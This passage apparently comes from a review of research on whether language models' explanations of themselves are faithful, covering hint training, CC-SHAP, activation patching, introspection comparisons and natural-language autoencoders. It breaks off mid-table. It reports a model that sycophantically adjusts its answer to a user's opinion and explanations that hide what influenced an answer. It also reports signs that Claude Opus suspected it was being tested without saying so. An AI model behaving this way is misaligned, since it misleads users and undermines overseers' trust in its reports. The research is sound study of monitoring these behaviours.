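Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to state the influence of hints. They ran a model on each question with and without a hint. A simulator then read the chain of thought from the hinted version and predicted the answer without the hint. If the prediction was wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning to state the hint's influence. It had up to ten attempts to get the simulator to predict correctly. They then trained the model towards the successful versions and away from the misleading ones.

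One question asked whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut after a husband had said he was saving it. The user added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion, argued that the offence was minor and answered no. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was unacceptable, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. When the user's opinion was removed, the model answered yes, which only the explanation given after training would have led a reader to expect.

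On SNLI questions, the share of influenced answers that the simulator identified rose from 12% to 87%, and it wrongly attributed the answer to the hint in under 3% of the other cases. Better prompts produced a much smaller gain. The improvement extended to kinds of hint not used in training, which suggests the model learned more than a few set phrases.

The training helped much less beyond hints in favour of an option. Hase and Potts separately trained models on ordinary related questions, made for instance by changing "most" to "least". Predictions improved by about 2 points, compared with 35 for hints, and on some datasets the gain came from more predictable answers rather than better explanations. They saw no transfer between the two kinds of training. On a score from 0 to 100 that rewards both catching influence and avoiding false alarms, Qwen3-235B rose from 34 to 72 for hints in favour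 of an option but only from 53 to 57 for hints against one.

Karvonen and colleagues cite this gap to warn that success with hints may overstate how well a model explains itself in general. When they trained models to judge claims from CHIVE, which covers a much wider range of behaviour, the models also improved on questions about hints.

### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these input-edit and hint tests measures faithfulness. The tests change a model's input and compare its outputs, so they measure *self-consistency*, which is whether those outputs agree with each other. A faithful model should be self-consistent, but an unfaithful one can be too, if it answers by one process and produces a matching explanation by another. A pass is also provisional, because another edit might reveal a contradiction.

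To compare the tests, they ran eight existing ones on 11 language models and five tasks. Three of the tests, with the percentage of e-SNLI examples that passed, were:

| Test | The model passes if | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, chat version | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a biasing hint | its answer stays the same, or it admits the influence | 1 | 38 | 100 |
| Add a mistake to the chain of thought | its answer changes | 58 | 18 | 0 |
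| Reword the chain of thought | its answer stays the same | 47 | 71 | 100 |

GPT-2 hardly responds to any of these changes, so it scores 100 on a test that counts this as perfect faithfulness and 0 on one that counts it as none. The tests might disagree because each detects a different way of being unfaithful, so their disagreement doesn't prove that they all miss faithfulness. A better argument is that two different internal processes can behave identically on every input tried, which also limits tests of prediction.

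The objection weakens the evidence from passed tests more than the evidence from failed ones. The model that called its own statement about monkeys absurd had not been using that statement consistently, regardless of what it computed internally.

Parcalabescu and Frank's alternative, CC-SHAP, leaves the question and the explanation as they are and compares how much each input token contributed to them. SHAP gives every input token *j* a contribution φⱼ to an output token. They divide it by the total size of all the contributions:

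rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ |φᵢ|

They average these ratios over the tokens of the answer, and separately over the tokens of the explanation. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the two resulting lists, which is 1 when the proportions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Here are invented contributions for the two classifiers from earlier, supposing that each wrote the explanation about the boy itself:

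| | "kicks" | "ball" | "sleeping" | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, both classifiers | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | |
| Verdict, comparing classifier | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| Verdict, keyword classifier | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.49 |

The measure correctly gives a higher score to the classifier that the explanation describes. Parcalabescu and Frank found low scores in real models. On e-SNLI, with the explanation after the answer, Llama 2 7B scored −0.11 and its chat version 0.13, while Mistral 7B scored −0.08 and its chat version 0.18. The low scores may be partly due to noise in the SHAP values, which they approximated from a small sample of the possible word combinations.

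CC-SHAP doesn't check the explanation's claims. The false explanation "The word 'sleeping' made no difference" could score well for the keyword classifier, because a model would probably need the word "sleeping" in its input to write that sentence. Parcalabescu and Frank concede that their measure is also a test of self-consistency, although they think it gets closer to the model's inner workings than comparing outputs does.

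### Intervening on activations

Yeo and colleagues went inside the model with *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. In one of their examples, two girls hang tinsel in a room with blue curtains, and the question is whether one can infer that the room has red curtains. The *clean* run uses this text. The *corrupted* run changes "blue" to "red" in the premise, which reverses the correct answer. The *patched* run also uses the altered text, but the researchers replace the activation at one token and one layer with the one from the clean run. The effect of that activation is:

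effect = p(patched) − p(corrupted)

where p is the probability of the original output. If the probability of "No" is 0.2 in the corrupted run and 0.6 after patching (invented numbers), the effect is 0.4. Repeating this for every layer and every token from the altered word onwards gives a grid of effects for the answer. The same procedure gives another grid for the explanation, averaged over its tokens. *Causal Faithfulness* is the cosine similarity between the two grids.

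They tested Gemma 2 models, now superseded, on 100 examples from each dataset, and calculated CC-SHAP for comparison:

| Model | Causal Faithfulness, CoS-E | CC-SHAP, CoS-E | Causal Faithfulness, ComVE | CC-SHAP, ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.13 | 0.62 | −0.06 | 0.82 |
| 2B, chat | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| 9B | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 9B, chat | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| 27B | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
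| 27B, chat | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

Chat versions had higher Causal Faithfulness than the models they came from. Causal Faithfulness was also higher for models whose explanations GPT-4o found more plausible, though Yeo and colleagues warn that six models are too few to conclude much. Causal Faithfulness and CC-SHAP often give conflicting results. On CoS-E, for example, the largest chat model had the lowest CC-SHAP score but nearly the highest Causal Faithfulness.

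Yeo and colleagues blame SHAP, which deletes words in arbitrary combinations and so runs the model on text unlike its training data. They tested SHAP and activation patching on pairs of ComVE sentences that differ in a few words, where only one sentence makes sense. For the sensible sentences, SHAP gave the differing words more weight than the rest only 12% of the time, while activation patching did so nearly 95% of the time.

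That comparison favours patching because the corrupted run differs from the clean run only at the swapped words, so restoring the activations there in the earliest layers undoes almost the whole change. For the same reason, the answer's grid and the explanation's grid will both tend to peak at those words, even if the two outputs share no later steps. A good control would be to run the model on an explanation written by a different model and calculate the score for that text. If that explanation scored about as well, the measure would be detecting something that any sensible explanation shares with the answer.

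Causal Faithfulness answers part of Parcalabescu and Frank's objection. It uses the model's internal activations, so it can give a low score when the answer and the explanation depend on the same words through different layers, a difference CC-SHAP can't detect. But it compares only where the important activations are, so two different computations in the same place would look alike. It also doesn't check the content of the explanation, so "The word 'blue' made no difference" could score well on this test too.

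A true explanation could even score badly. "I ignored the boy kicking the ball" would be a true explanation of the keyword classifier's verdict, but writing it would require using words that played no part in that verdict. An explanation has to depend on the computation it describes, but it doesn't have to use the same words in the same proportions as that computation does. This casts doubt on Wiegreffe and colleagues' view that feature-importance agreement is necessary for faithfulness.

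As with Gemma's randomNum error, editing the prompt isn't enough to test an explanation's claims about the model's internal steps. Removing the user's opinion shows that the opinion changed gpt-oss-120b's answer about the doughnut, but it doesn't show that the model had first judged the act unacceptable. To check that, a researcher would have to find this judgement in the activations, alter it, and see whether the explanation changes accordingly.

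## Comparisons between a model's account of itself and an outsider's

If a model's explanations draw on its own computation, the model should explain itself more accurately than an outsider can. Researchers test this by training the target model and a different model on the same facts about the target, then comparing their accuracy on new questions. The outsider has only the training examples, while the target also has its own weights and activations. If the target is more accurate, this suggests it has *privileged access*, meaning information about its internals that it can use and an outside observer cannot. If the two are equally accurate, this suggests that both learned what they know from the examples.

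### Predicting one's own answers

The standard version of this test comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked models about their behaviour in hypothetical situations. For example, if a model would continue the text "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", it should answer "u" when asked for the second character of its response. They also asked models whether they would continue a number sequence with an even number, or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers asked for a property of the response because a model asked for the whole response could ignore the hypothetical framing and just continue the text.

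They trained each model on 30,000 examples from six datasets and tested it on six others. Learning to predict itself slightly changes a model's behaviour, so the outsider learned from the target's behaviour after that training. The percentages of correct predictions for two of the models, both since superseded, were:

| Predictor | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5 | 36.6 |
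| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 49.4 |

GPT-4o was not simply the better predictor, or it would have been more accurate in both columns. A shortage of examples doesn't explain the gap either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 training examples.

Two further results are hard to explain by training data alone. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, yet the trained models also predicted their less likely answers fairly well. If a model names "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. On such questions, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points after training on its own behaviour, compared with 21.3 after cross-training. Binder and colleagues also took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers,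 with no questions about itself. Where this changed its behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

The researchers suggest that the models do this by *self-simulation*. Earlier layers might work out "Fuji", and later layers might pick out its second letter. The researchers didn't look inside the models, but self-simulation would explain why the models failed on longer responses. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story.

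Llama also lost its advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?", which is closer to what people want explained. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Even where self-simulation works, it only lets a model predict what it would say. A model could predict perfectly that it would answer "Fuji" without being able to report anything about why it prefers Fuji to Everest.

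### The control with a near-copy

GPT-4o and Llama are very different models, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Suppose one model usually answers "Fuji", another usually answers "Everest", and each leans towards its own usual answer when predicting any model's answer. The Fuji model will predict itself better than the Everest model can. But a third model that also usually answers "Fuji" would predict it equally well, so the advantage would come from similarity rather than from access that only the target has.

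Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this. They used 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, including versions of the same model trained from different random starting points. For a pair of sentences, only one of them grammatical, they measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it gave them:

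Δdirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They also asked the model which sentence was better and measured how strongly it preferred one answer over the other (Δmeta). If a model has access to its own knowledge of language, its Δmeta should correlate more with its own Δdirect than with the Δdirect of a near-copy.

Song and colleagues found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities about as well as they matched those of near-copies and other models in its family. The correlations within a single model never exceeded 0.25, and those with unrelated models were only 0.03 lower. Once the researchers accounted for how similar two models' probabilities were, being the same model made no further difference. They got the same result when models chose between two possible next words, whether the text came from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense or random sequences of words.

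This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because Song and colleagues didn't train their models to report on themselves. Binder and colleagues' models also did badly before training, with GPT-4o scoring only 32.6% on itself. The control is the more important contribution, because a target that beats a distant outsider may still do no better than a close relative, in which case the result is evidence of similarity.

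### Training on explanations computed from the target

Predicting one's own output is a long way from explaining it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* applies the comparison to questions about a model's internals, with training data that comes from the target model. In the training loss, the researchers replace the annotator's sentence with the result of a procedure T that runs the target and records what happens:

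L(φ) = −Σ log p(T(θ, q) | q; φ)

As before, φ and θ are the weights of the explainer and the target. The sum runs over questions q about the target.

There are three types of question:

| Question | How the researchers compute the answer | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does this direction in the activations respond to? | Find the description that best predicts where the direction is active | "city names", for a direction active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" |
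| What happens if an activation is replaced? | Copy it from a run on "Rome is the capital of" into a run on "Paris is the capital of" | The output changes from France to Italy |
| What happens if part of the input is removed? | Delete a hint from a multiple-choice question and run the model again | The answer changes from B to C |

The "privileged access hypothesis" is that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain those same computations. Barez and colleagues now list it among the core hypotheses of research on models' internal mechanisms.

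For the first type of question, the target model was Llama-3.1-8B. The training directions were sparse autoencoder features, with descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public library. The researchers inserted each direction into the explainer's input in place of a word, and the explainer described it. They tested the explainer on features left out of training, and a language model rated how well its descriptions matched Neuronpedia's. A harder test used full activations from web text, which usually combine several features. In this test, a simulator used the explainer's description to predict where the direction would be active. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, multiplied by 100.

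| Explainer | New features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, inputs not aligned beforehand | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, inputs aligned beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with no training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

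Llama-3.1-8B did far better on full activations than Qwen3-8B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. Both outsiders also did worse than a method that just looks up the most similar training feature and repeats its description.

However, Qwen and the 70-billion-parameter Llama were at a disadvantage because they needed a conversion to turn the target's activations into numbers they could use. The larger Llama scored 12.6 when this conversion started from random values, and 33.8 when the researchers first trained the conversion to match the target's activations to Llama's on ordinary text. They tried Qwen only with a random start, so its score of 21.1 probably understates what it could do.

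The results for closely related models fit the hypothesis poorly. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and very similar training, did as well as the target on both tests. When Gemma-2-9B was the target, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 on new features, compared with 43.5 for Gemma-2-9B itself and 34.5 for Llama-3.1-8B.

A model that was the target, or close to it, needed much less training data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 89% of its final score on full activations and 71% of its final score on new features. Qwen reached 46% and 35% of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's. The lookup method needed about a hundred times as much data as Llama to do comparably well. But on full activations, 89% of Llama's final score is about 44, barely more than it scored without training when given five attempts, so most of the benefit there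 came from an ability the model already had.

For the other two types of question, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B explained themselves and each other. To be counted as correct, an explainer had to say whether the target's output would change and also give the resulting output:

| Question | Target | Target explaining itself | Other model explaining it | Target without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing an activation | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
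| Replacing an activation | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Removing a hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

Whichever model was the target, it outperformed the other on both tasks, so again the result can't be due to one model being the better explainer overall. The low scores without training are consistent with hint experiments, which have shown that models often don't report what influenced them.

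The researchers acknowledge that, strictly speaking, their explainer does not explain itself. They train the explainer but leave the target unchanged, so the two are different models after training. The comparison is therefore between two outsiders, one of which started as a copy of the target. The researchers accept this because explaining the original model is more useful to them than meeting a strict definition of self-explanation. But it makes the tie with Llama-3-8B less surprising, since even the trained copy is only very similar to the target.

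Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how prompt edits would change its behaviour. To keep the explainer closer to the target, they added a penalty for answering ordinary prompts differently from the original model. The trained model's behaviour on those prompts stayed almost unchanged, but its predictions about itself didn't improve.

### A tie on natural behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also compared self-training with cross-training on CHIVE's claims about what changes a model's behaviour in ordinary conversations. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 claims about Qwen, and separately on the same number about Llama. Each model read a conversation and answered a yes-or-no question about whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour.

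On about 1,400 to 1,500 new claims for each target, the target did no better than the outsider in either direction. All four trained models matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversation and had no training on these claims. It therefore seems that any good reader of the conversation could have found the useful information.

The result is striking because the same two models had shown an advantage for the target in the hint task. Karvonen and colleagues are uncertain why the results differ. One possibility they raise is that privileged access is fragile, since Binder and colleagues, using different models, did not find it for hints. Another is that a varied task needs more data. Both models would first have to learn how the target generally behaves, which is a short stage in the hint task, before the target could learn to use any private information.

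### The kind of question

A simpler explanation is that the hint task rewards self-simulation. To get full credit, the explainer must name the letter that the target would choose without the hint. Qwen can do this by answering the multiple-choice question itself, because its own answer is what it has to predict, whereas Llama has to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong and which wrong answers it chooses.

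The scores partly support this. On whether the answer would change at all, Llama's advantage in explaining itself was only about 3 points (74.2 compared with 71.3 for Qwen). But Qwen kept a large advantage, 87.0 to 70.5, so naming the new letter can't account for the whole difference. Self-simulation could still help, because a model that knows what it would answer without the hint can compare that with the answer it gave.

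Self-simulation is much harder to apply to CHIVE's questions. The behaviour usually occurs somewhere in a long reply, and the label depends on how often it occurs across many replies. For the randomNum error, the model would have to anticipate its explanation of an entire script, with and without new parameter names, before giving a one-word answer. Binder and colleagues' models also failed on long responses. Their tie on "Are you sure?" might have a similar cause, since the model has to anticipate both an answer and its reaction to being doubted.

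One could test this by keeping the hints the same and varying the response length from one letter to a full discussion. If self-simulation explains the advantage, the advantage should shrink as responses get longer.

### Whether the explainer receives activations

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, give a different explanation of why models describe their own internals best. A model already computes with its own representations, so a copy of the target can use the target's activations as they are, while an outsider first has to learn how to convert them. On this view, the advantage comes from the architecture and doesn't imply that a model has any special ability to examine itself.

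They argue this without testing it, but the feature-description results support it well. Aligning the inputs nearly tripled the larger Llama's score on full activations. The explainers' scores on full activations also roughly track how similar their activations are to the target's. On one measure, the similarity was 97% for Llama-3-8B, 85% for the Instruct version, 21% for the larger Llama after alignment and 0.1% for Qwen, and the scores fall in the same order.

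The other tasks show that difficulty reading the target's activations can't be the whole explanation. In the activation-replacement task, the researchers retrained each target's explainer without giving it the activation. Qwen still got 59.9% right about itself, more than Llama got about Qwen with the activation (54.1%). Llama got 45.2% right about itself, while Qwen got 41.7% right about Llama. The hint task is entirely in text, so the explainer had no activations to convert. Shared weights still help in these cases, probably because the explainer gives much the same answers as the target.

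The studies may therefore be measuring at least two advantages. A copy of the target can make better use of the target's activations, and it can predict short outputs by producing them itself. Neither advantage would help much with CHIVE's claims, because the explainers received no activations and the relevant outputs were long.

### What counts as privileged

Researchers disagree partly about which outsider the target model must outperform. Binder and colleagues count a fact as introspective if the target can report it and a stronger model couldn't, even with the target's training data. "I am GPT-4o" doesn't qualify because the training data probably includes it. In their experiments, the outsider didn't have all that data, so they assumed that examples of the target's behaviour were roughly as good. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* requires only that the target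 outperform other models trained on the same explanations. Song and colleagues' control requires the target to outperform a near-copy of itself.

These standards can lead to opposite conclusions from the same results. Llama-3.1-8B scores 49.7 on full activations, well above Qwen's 21.1 but almost the same as Llama-3-8B's 49.3. Whether it has privileged access therefore depends on which of the two other models is the relevant outsider, and it does only if that model is Qwen.

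Singh and colleagues describe a stricter proposal from a later paper by Song, Lederman and others, under which a model's account of itself must be more reliable than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. Such a process may be far simpler than another language model. In one earlier study, models saw example sentences with labels computed from their own activations, and had to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues matched the models' accuracy with a simple linear classifier that received only the embeddings of the input words, which weakens the evidence that the models could monitor those activations. Another team had models predict how strongly they held a belief when the prompt contradicted it, and a similar classifier did at least as well.

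The comparison also depends on what the outsider is allowed to do. Singh and colleagues discuss an experiment by Plunkett and others, who trained GPT-4o to choose between products, such as refrigerators, on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person gave random importance to five attributes, and the model saw only example choices. When asked how much each attribute mattered, the trained model gave answers that correlated at 0.54 with the weights driving its choices, compared with 0.10 for the original GPT-4o. Its answers therefore contained information that an outsider couldn't guess from the question alone. But an outsider who can query the model thousands of times can recover the weights from its choices, which is how the experimenters measured them.

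Singh and colleagues think introspection in a strong sense requires both privileged access and *second-order computation*, in which part of the model represents something about its other internal states. A rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get unusually large could be quite accurate, but it would fail the second requirement because it only reacts to their size. Self-simulation fails it too, because the model only computes its answer and reads off a property of that answer.

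Singh and colleagues used open models to repeat an Anthropic experiment in which Claude models sometimes detected that researchers had added a concept to their activations. They added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, for instance by describing it as obsessed with apples. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these cases as tampering with their activations. Offering "prompt manipulation" as an option didn't solve the problem. With one wording of the instructions, Llama identified 40% of the real injections correctly and called 38% prompt manipulation. The models' reports may reflect only that something was unusual.

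That is a reasonable standard for claims about self-awareness, but an explanation can be functionally grounded without meeting it. A model's explanation that its answer depended on a hint is grounded if the answer did depend on the hint in the way described, whether the model arrived at the explanation by monitoring itself, simulating its answer or learning from thousands of examples.

### An outsider can be right

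The comparison therefore tests where an explanation's information comes from more than whether the explanation is true. GPT-4o had no access to Llama's weights or activations, but it correctly predicted 76.5% of Llama's reactions to "Are you sure?", slightly more than Llama did. Someone trying to predict those reactions would have no reason to prefer Llama's own predictions. Conversely, a model's advantage over an outsider doesn't make its account reliable. Llama beat GPT-4o by almost 17 points at predicting its own short responses, but still got more than half of them wrong.

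An outsider's explanation may also depend on the particular model it explains. When Qwen is trained on the results of replacing Llama's activations, what it learns depends on Llama's weights, because the results do. Qwen would probably need new training data from another model to explain that model well.

Measuring how much of an outsider's knowledge is specific to the target requires a separate test. In the CHIVE comparison, Opus had no training on the target's behaviour but did about as well as the models that had, so the trained models may mostly have learned how language models respond to prompts in general. It would help to test the predictor trained on Qwen's behaviour on claims about Llama. If its accuracy hardly fell, little of its knowledge would be specific to Qwen.

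Checking an explanation requires evidence from the target, whoever produced the explanation, and that evidence can be faulty. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports a manual review of 100 explainer descriptions that had scored zero. Only about 27% were clear mistakes by the explainer, while around 44% scored zero because Neuronpedia's description was poor. For example, one feature was active on phrases such as "rather than". Neuronpedia described it as being about computational and algorithmic terms, but the explainer correctly described it as responding to comparisons and contrasts.

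## Explanations trained to reconstruct a model's activations

An explainer trained on reference descriptions also learns their mistakes, and some of Neuronpedia's descriptions were poor. Training a *natural-language autoencoder* requires no reference descriptions. One model describes an activation in words, another reconstructs the activation from those words alone, and training rewards both when the reconstruction is close to the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) and used it to look for information that Claude models had computed but left out of their output.

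### From an activation to text and back

The verbalizer receives the activation from one token at one layer of the target model, inserted into its prompt in place of a word. It then generates a description of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and outputs a list of numbers as its estimate of the activation. Both start as copies of the target model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation.

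Write *h* for the activation, *z* for the description and R(z) for the reconstructor's guess. Training minimises the squared distance between the activation and the guess:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers scale every activation to length 1, so only its direction counts. The reconstructor learns by moving its guess closer to *h*. The verbalizer outputs words, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

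FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable English. In some early runs, the verbalizer's output degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The English comes from a preparatory stage, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. The researchers trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, they penalised the verbalizer for departing too far from how it wrote after this stage.

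The method still partly depends on other people's, or other models', ideas of a good explanation, because it starts from one language model's guess, made from the text alone, at what another would be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that this introduces unknown biases.

### Why the text has to depend on the model

Unlike an explainer trained on annotators' sentences, the verbalizer receives only the activation, not the input or the answer. The target model computes this activation from the input with its weights θ. If the description ignored the activation, the reconstructor could do no better than guess the average activation, and the FVE would be 0. An FVE of 0.6 or more therefore requires the description to carry information from inside the target model.

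However, much of that information may be about the input. An activation holds a good deal of information about the text the model has just read, so a summary of that text would help to rebuild it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, cites a study by Audrey Anurin in which descriptions of one model's activations could still be used to rebuild another model's. Reconstruction got worse by the equivalent of roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. A fair part of each description would therefore fit any model that had read the same text.

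### What the original study found

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions revealed facts that the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder's score on one set of classification questions rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all these tests, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing autoencoders.

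The case studies are more interesting. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the description mentioned "rabbit", which the model had not yet written. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words such as "carrots", which became "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each version and took the difference:

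Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

Adding a multiple of Δ to the model's activation at the line break made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead in about half of the attempts.

In another experiment, a user asked for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd answers more often than when they steered it with a random direction. This is better evidence than the couplet, where adding a direction associated with "mouse" might just have made that word more likely. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the setup, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

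They also used the descriptions to look for signs that Opus suspected it was being tested. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10, Opus's output never expressed any suspicion. The signs became more common when the researchers steered Opus towards such suspicion and tended to be rarer when they made the prompts more realistic.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the descriptions often contain false statements about the input. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training. Statements are more reliable when they concern the general theme rather than details, or when they recur at neighbouring tokens. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. The researchers recommend using the descriptions to generate hypotheses and checking those hypotheses by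 other means.

### How little a false claim costs

Denamganaï measured how much a false claim in a description affects the reconstruction. The study used a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and activations from 40 real chatbot conversations. Another language model rewrote each description to change one claim while keeping nearly everything else the same. In one case, a user's question about "trademark" compliance became one about "copyright".

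Given 40 activations to choose from, the reconstructor matched the original description to the right one 95.0% of the time and the altered description 94.9% of the time. Replacing the claim with a false one raised the reconstruction error, measured as the angle between the rebuilt activation and the real one, by an average of 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim raised it more, by 1.78 degrees, and using the description of a different conversation raised it by 23.86 degrees.

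The error increased only slightly because changing one word moved the reconstructed activation almost at right angles to the existing error. The reconstruction was already about 22 degrees from the real activation, and the edit moved it by about 1.6 degrees. If the movement were at exactly a right angle, the new error would be the angle whose cosine is cos 22° × cos 1.6°, or about 22.06 degrees.

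Denamganaï compared each original explanation with versions containing one false claim. The reconstruction from the original was closer to the activation 60.2% of the time, but the margin of error for these 35 conversations includes the 50% expected from guessing. This fits Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average.

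Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true, which weakens the experiment. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had a language model check descriptions from a released autoencoder for the same target model. It found that the source text contradicted or did not support 92.6% of the claims in them. Many of Denamganaï's edits may therefore have replaced one false claim with another. If so, 60.2% is a poor estimate of how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones, but this would give little reason to trust the descriptions.

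Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reached a similar result with a larger sample. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in descriptions of web text, and only about 2% of the changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. The 2% is a lower bound, since the method also missed most cases where a topic was known to be in the activation. Rewording a description left its score high, but hiding its content words made the score fall sharply, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the gist.

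Training can even reward false wording. Dingeto studied this with artificial texts in which he knew every fact. In all five standard runs, verbalizers and reconstructors developed *private codes*, meaning that the reconstruction depended on false words. This dependence mostly disappeared when a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer read the same descriptions. Such codes don't seem to explain the failures of the released autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and Denamganaï also found that most paraphrases did little damage.

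The preparatory stage greatly affects the content of the descriptions but has very little effect on the score. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) started one autoencoder from deliberately implausible descriptions, such as calling a baking recipe a text about dogs. According to Denamganaï's summary, it ended with an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal autoencoder, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. Two sets of descriptions can therefore contradict each other about what the activations contain and still support nearly equal reconstructions.

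### Identifying without explaining

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the test itself, because a description can identify an activation and still be wrong about what it does. Suppose a description links an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry", and adds that it represents a decision by the model to soften bad news. The link to apologetic words identifies the activation, but the reconstruction may not depend on the claim about softening bad news, which is about what the activation does. Replacing that claim with one that the model was estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as much as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

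Changing "reward" to "penalty" moved the reconstruction enough to alter Opus's answers, so words about function can affect the score. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but argue that a word's effect on the score depends on where it moves the reconstruction, not on whether it is true. They seem right that the objective doesn't guarantee true accounts of function. The claims that Denamganaï and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered or removed were about the input text, however, so their results don't show how often false accounts of function lower the score in practice.

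Šekrst and Geld's most practical complaint is about the advice to confirm each hypothesis by other means. Researchers can do this for a hypothesis about a rhyme, but there may be no independent record to check when the hypothesis is that a model suspects a test or hides a goal. The experiments on suspicion show that something in Opus differs between tests and ordinary use. That could be a belief about being tested or just a response to artificial-looking prompts, and either would change in the same way when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld worry that readers will miss such distinctions when Anthropic's public account of the method, *Natural language autoencoders*, has a heading about "what Claude thinks but doesn't say".

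### Presence, description and cause

Take the statement that Opus was planning to end the couplet with "rabbit", and did so because of that plan. It makes three claims, and each can be true without the next:

- *Presence*: the activation at the line break contains information about rabbits.
- *Correct description*: that information is a planned rhyme, and not, for instance, a general association with carrots.
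- *Causal role*: the plan is why the model wrote "rabbit".

The tests in use reach different parts of this:

| Test | Presence | Correct description | Causal role |
|---|---|---|---|
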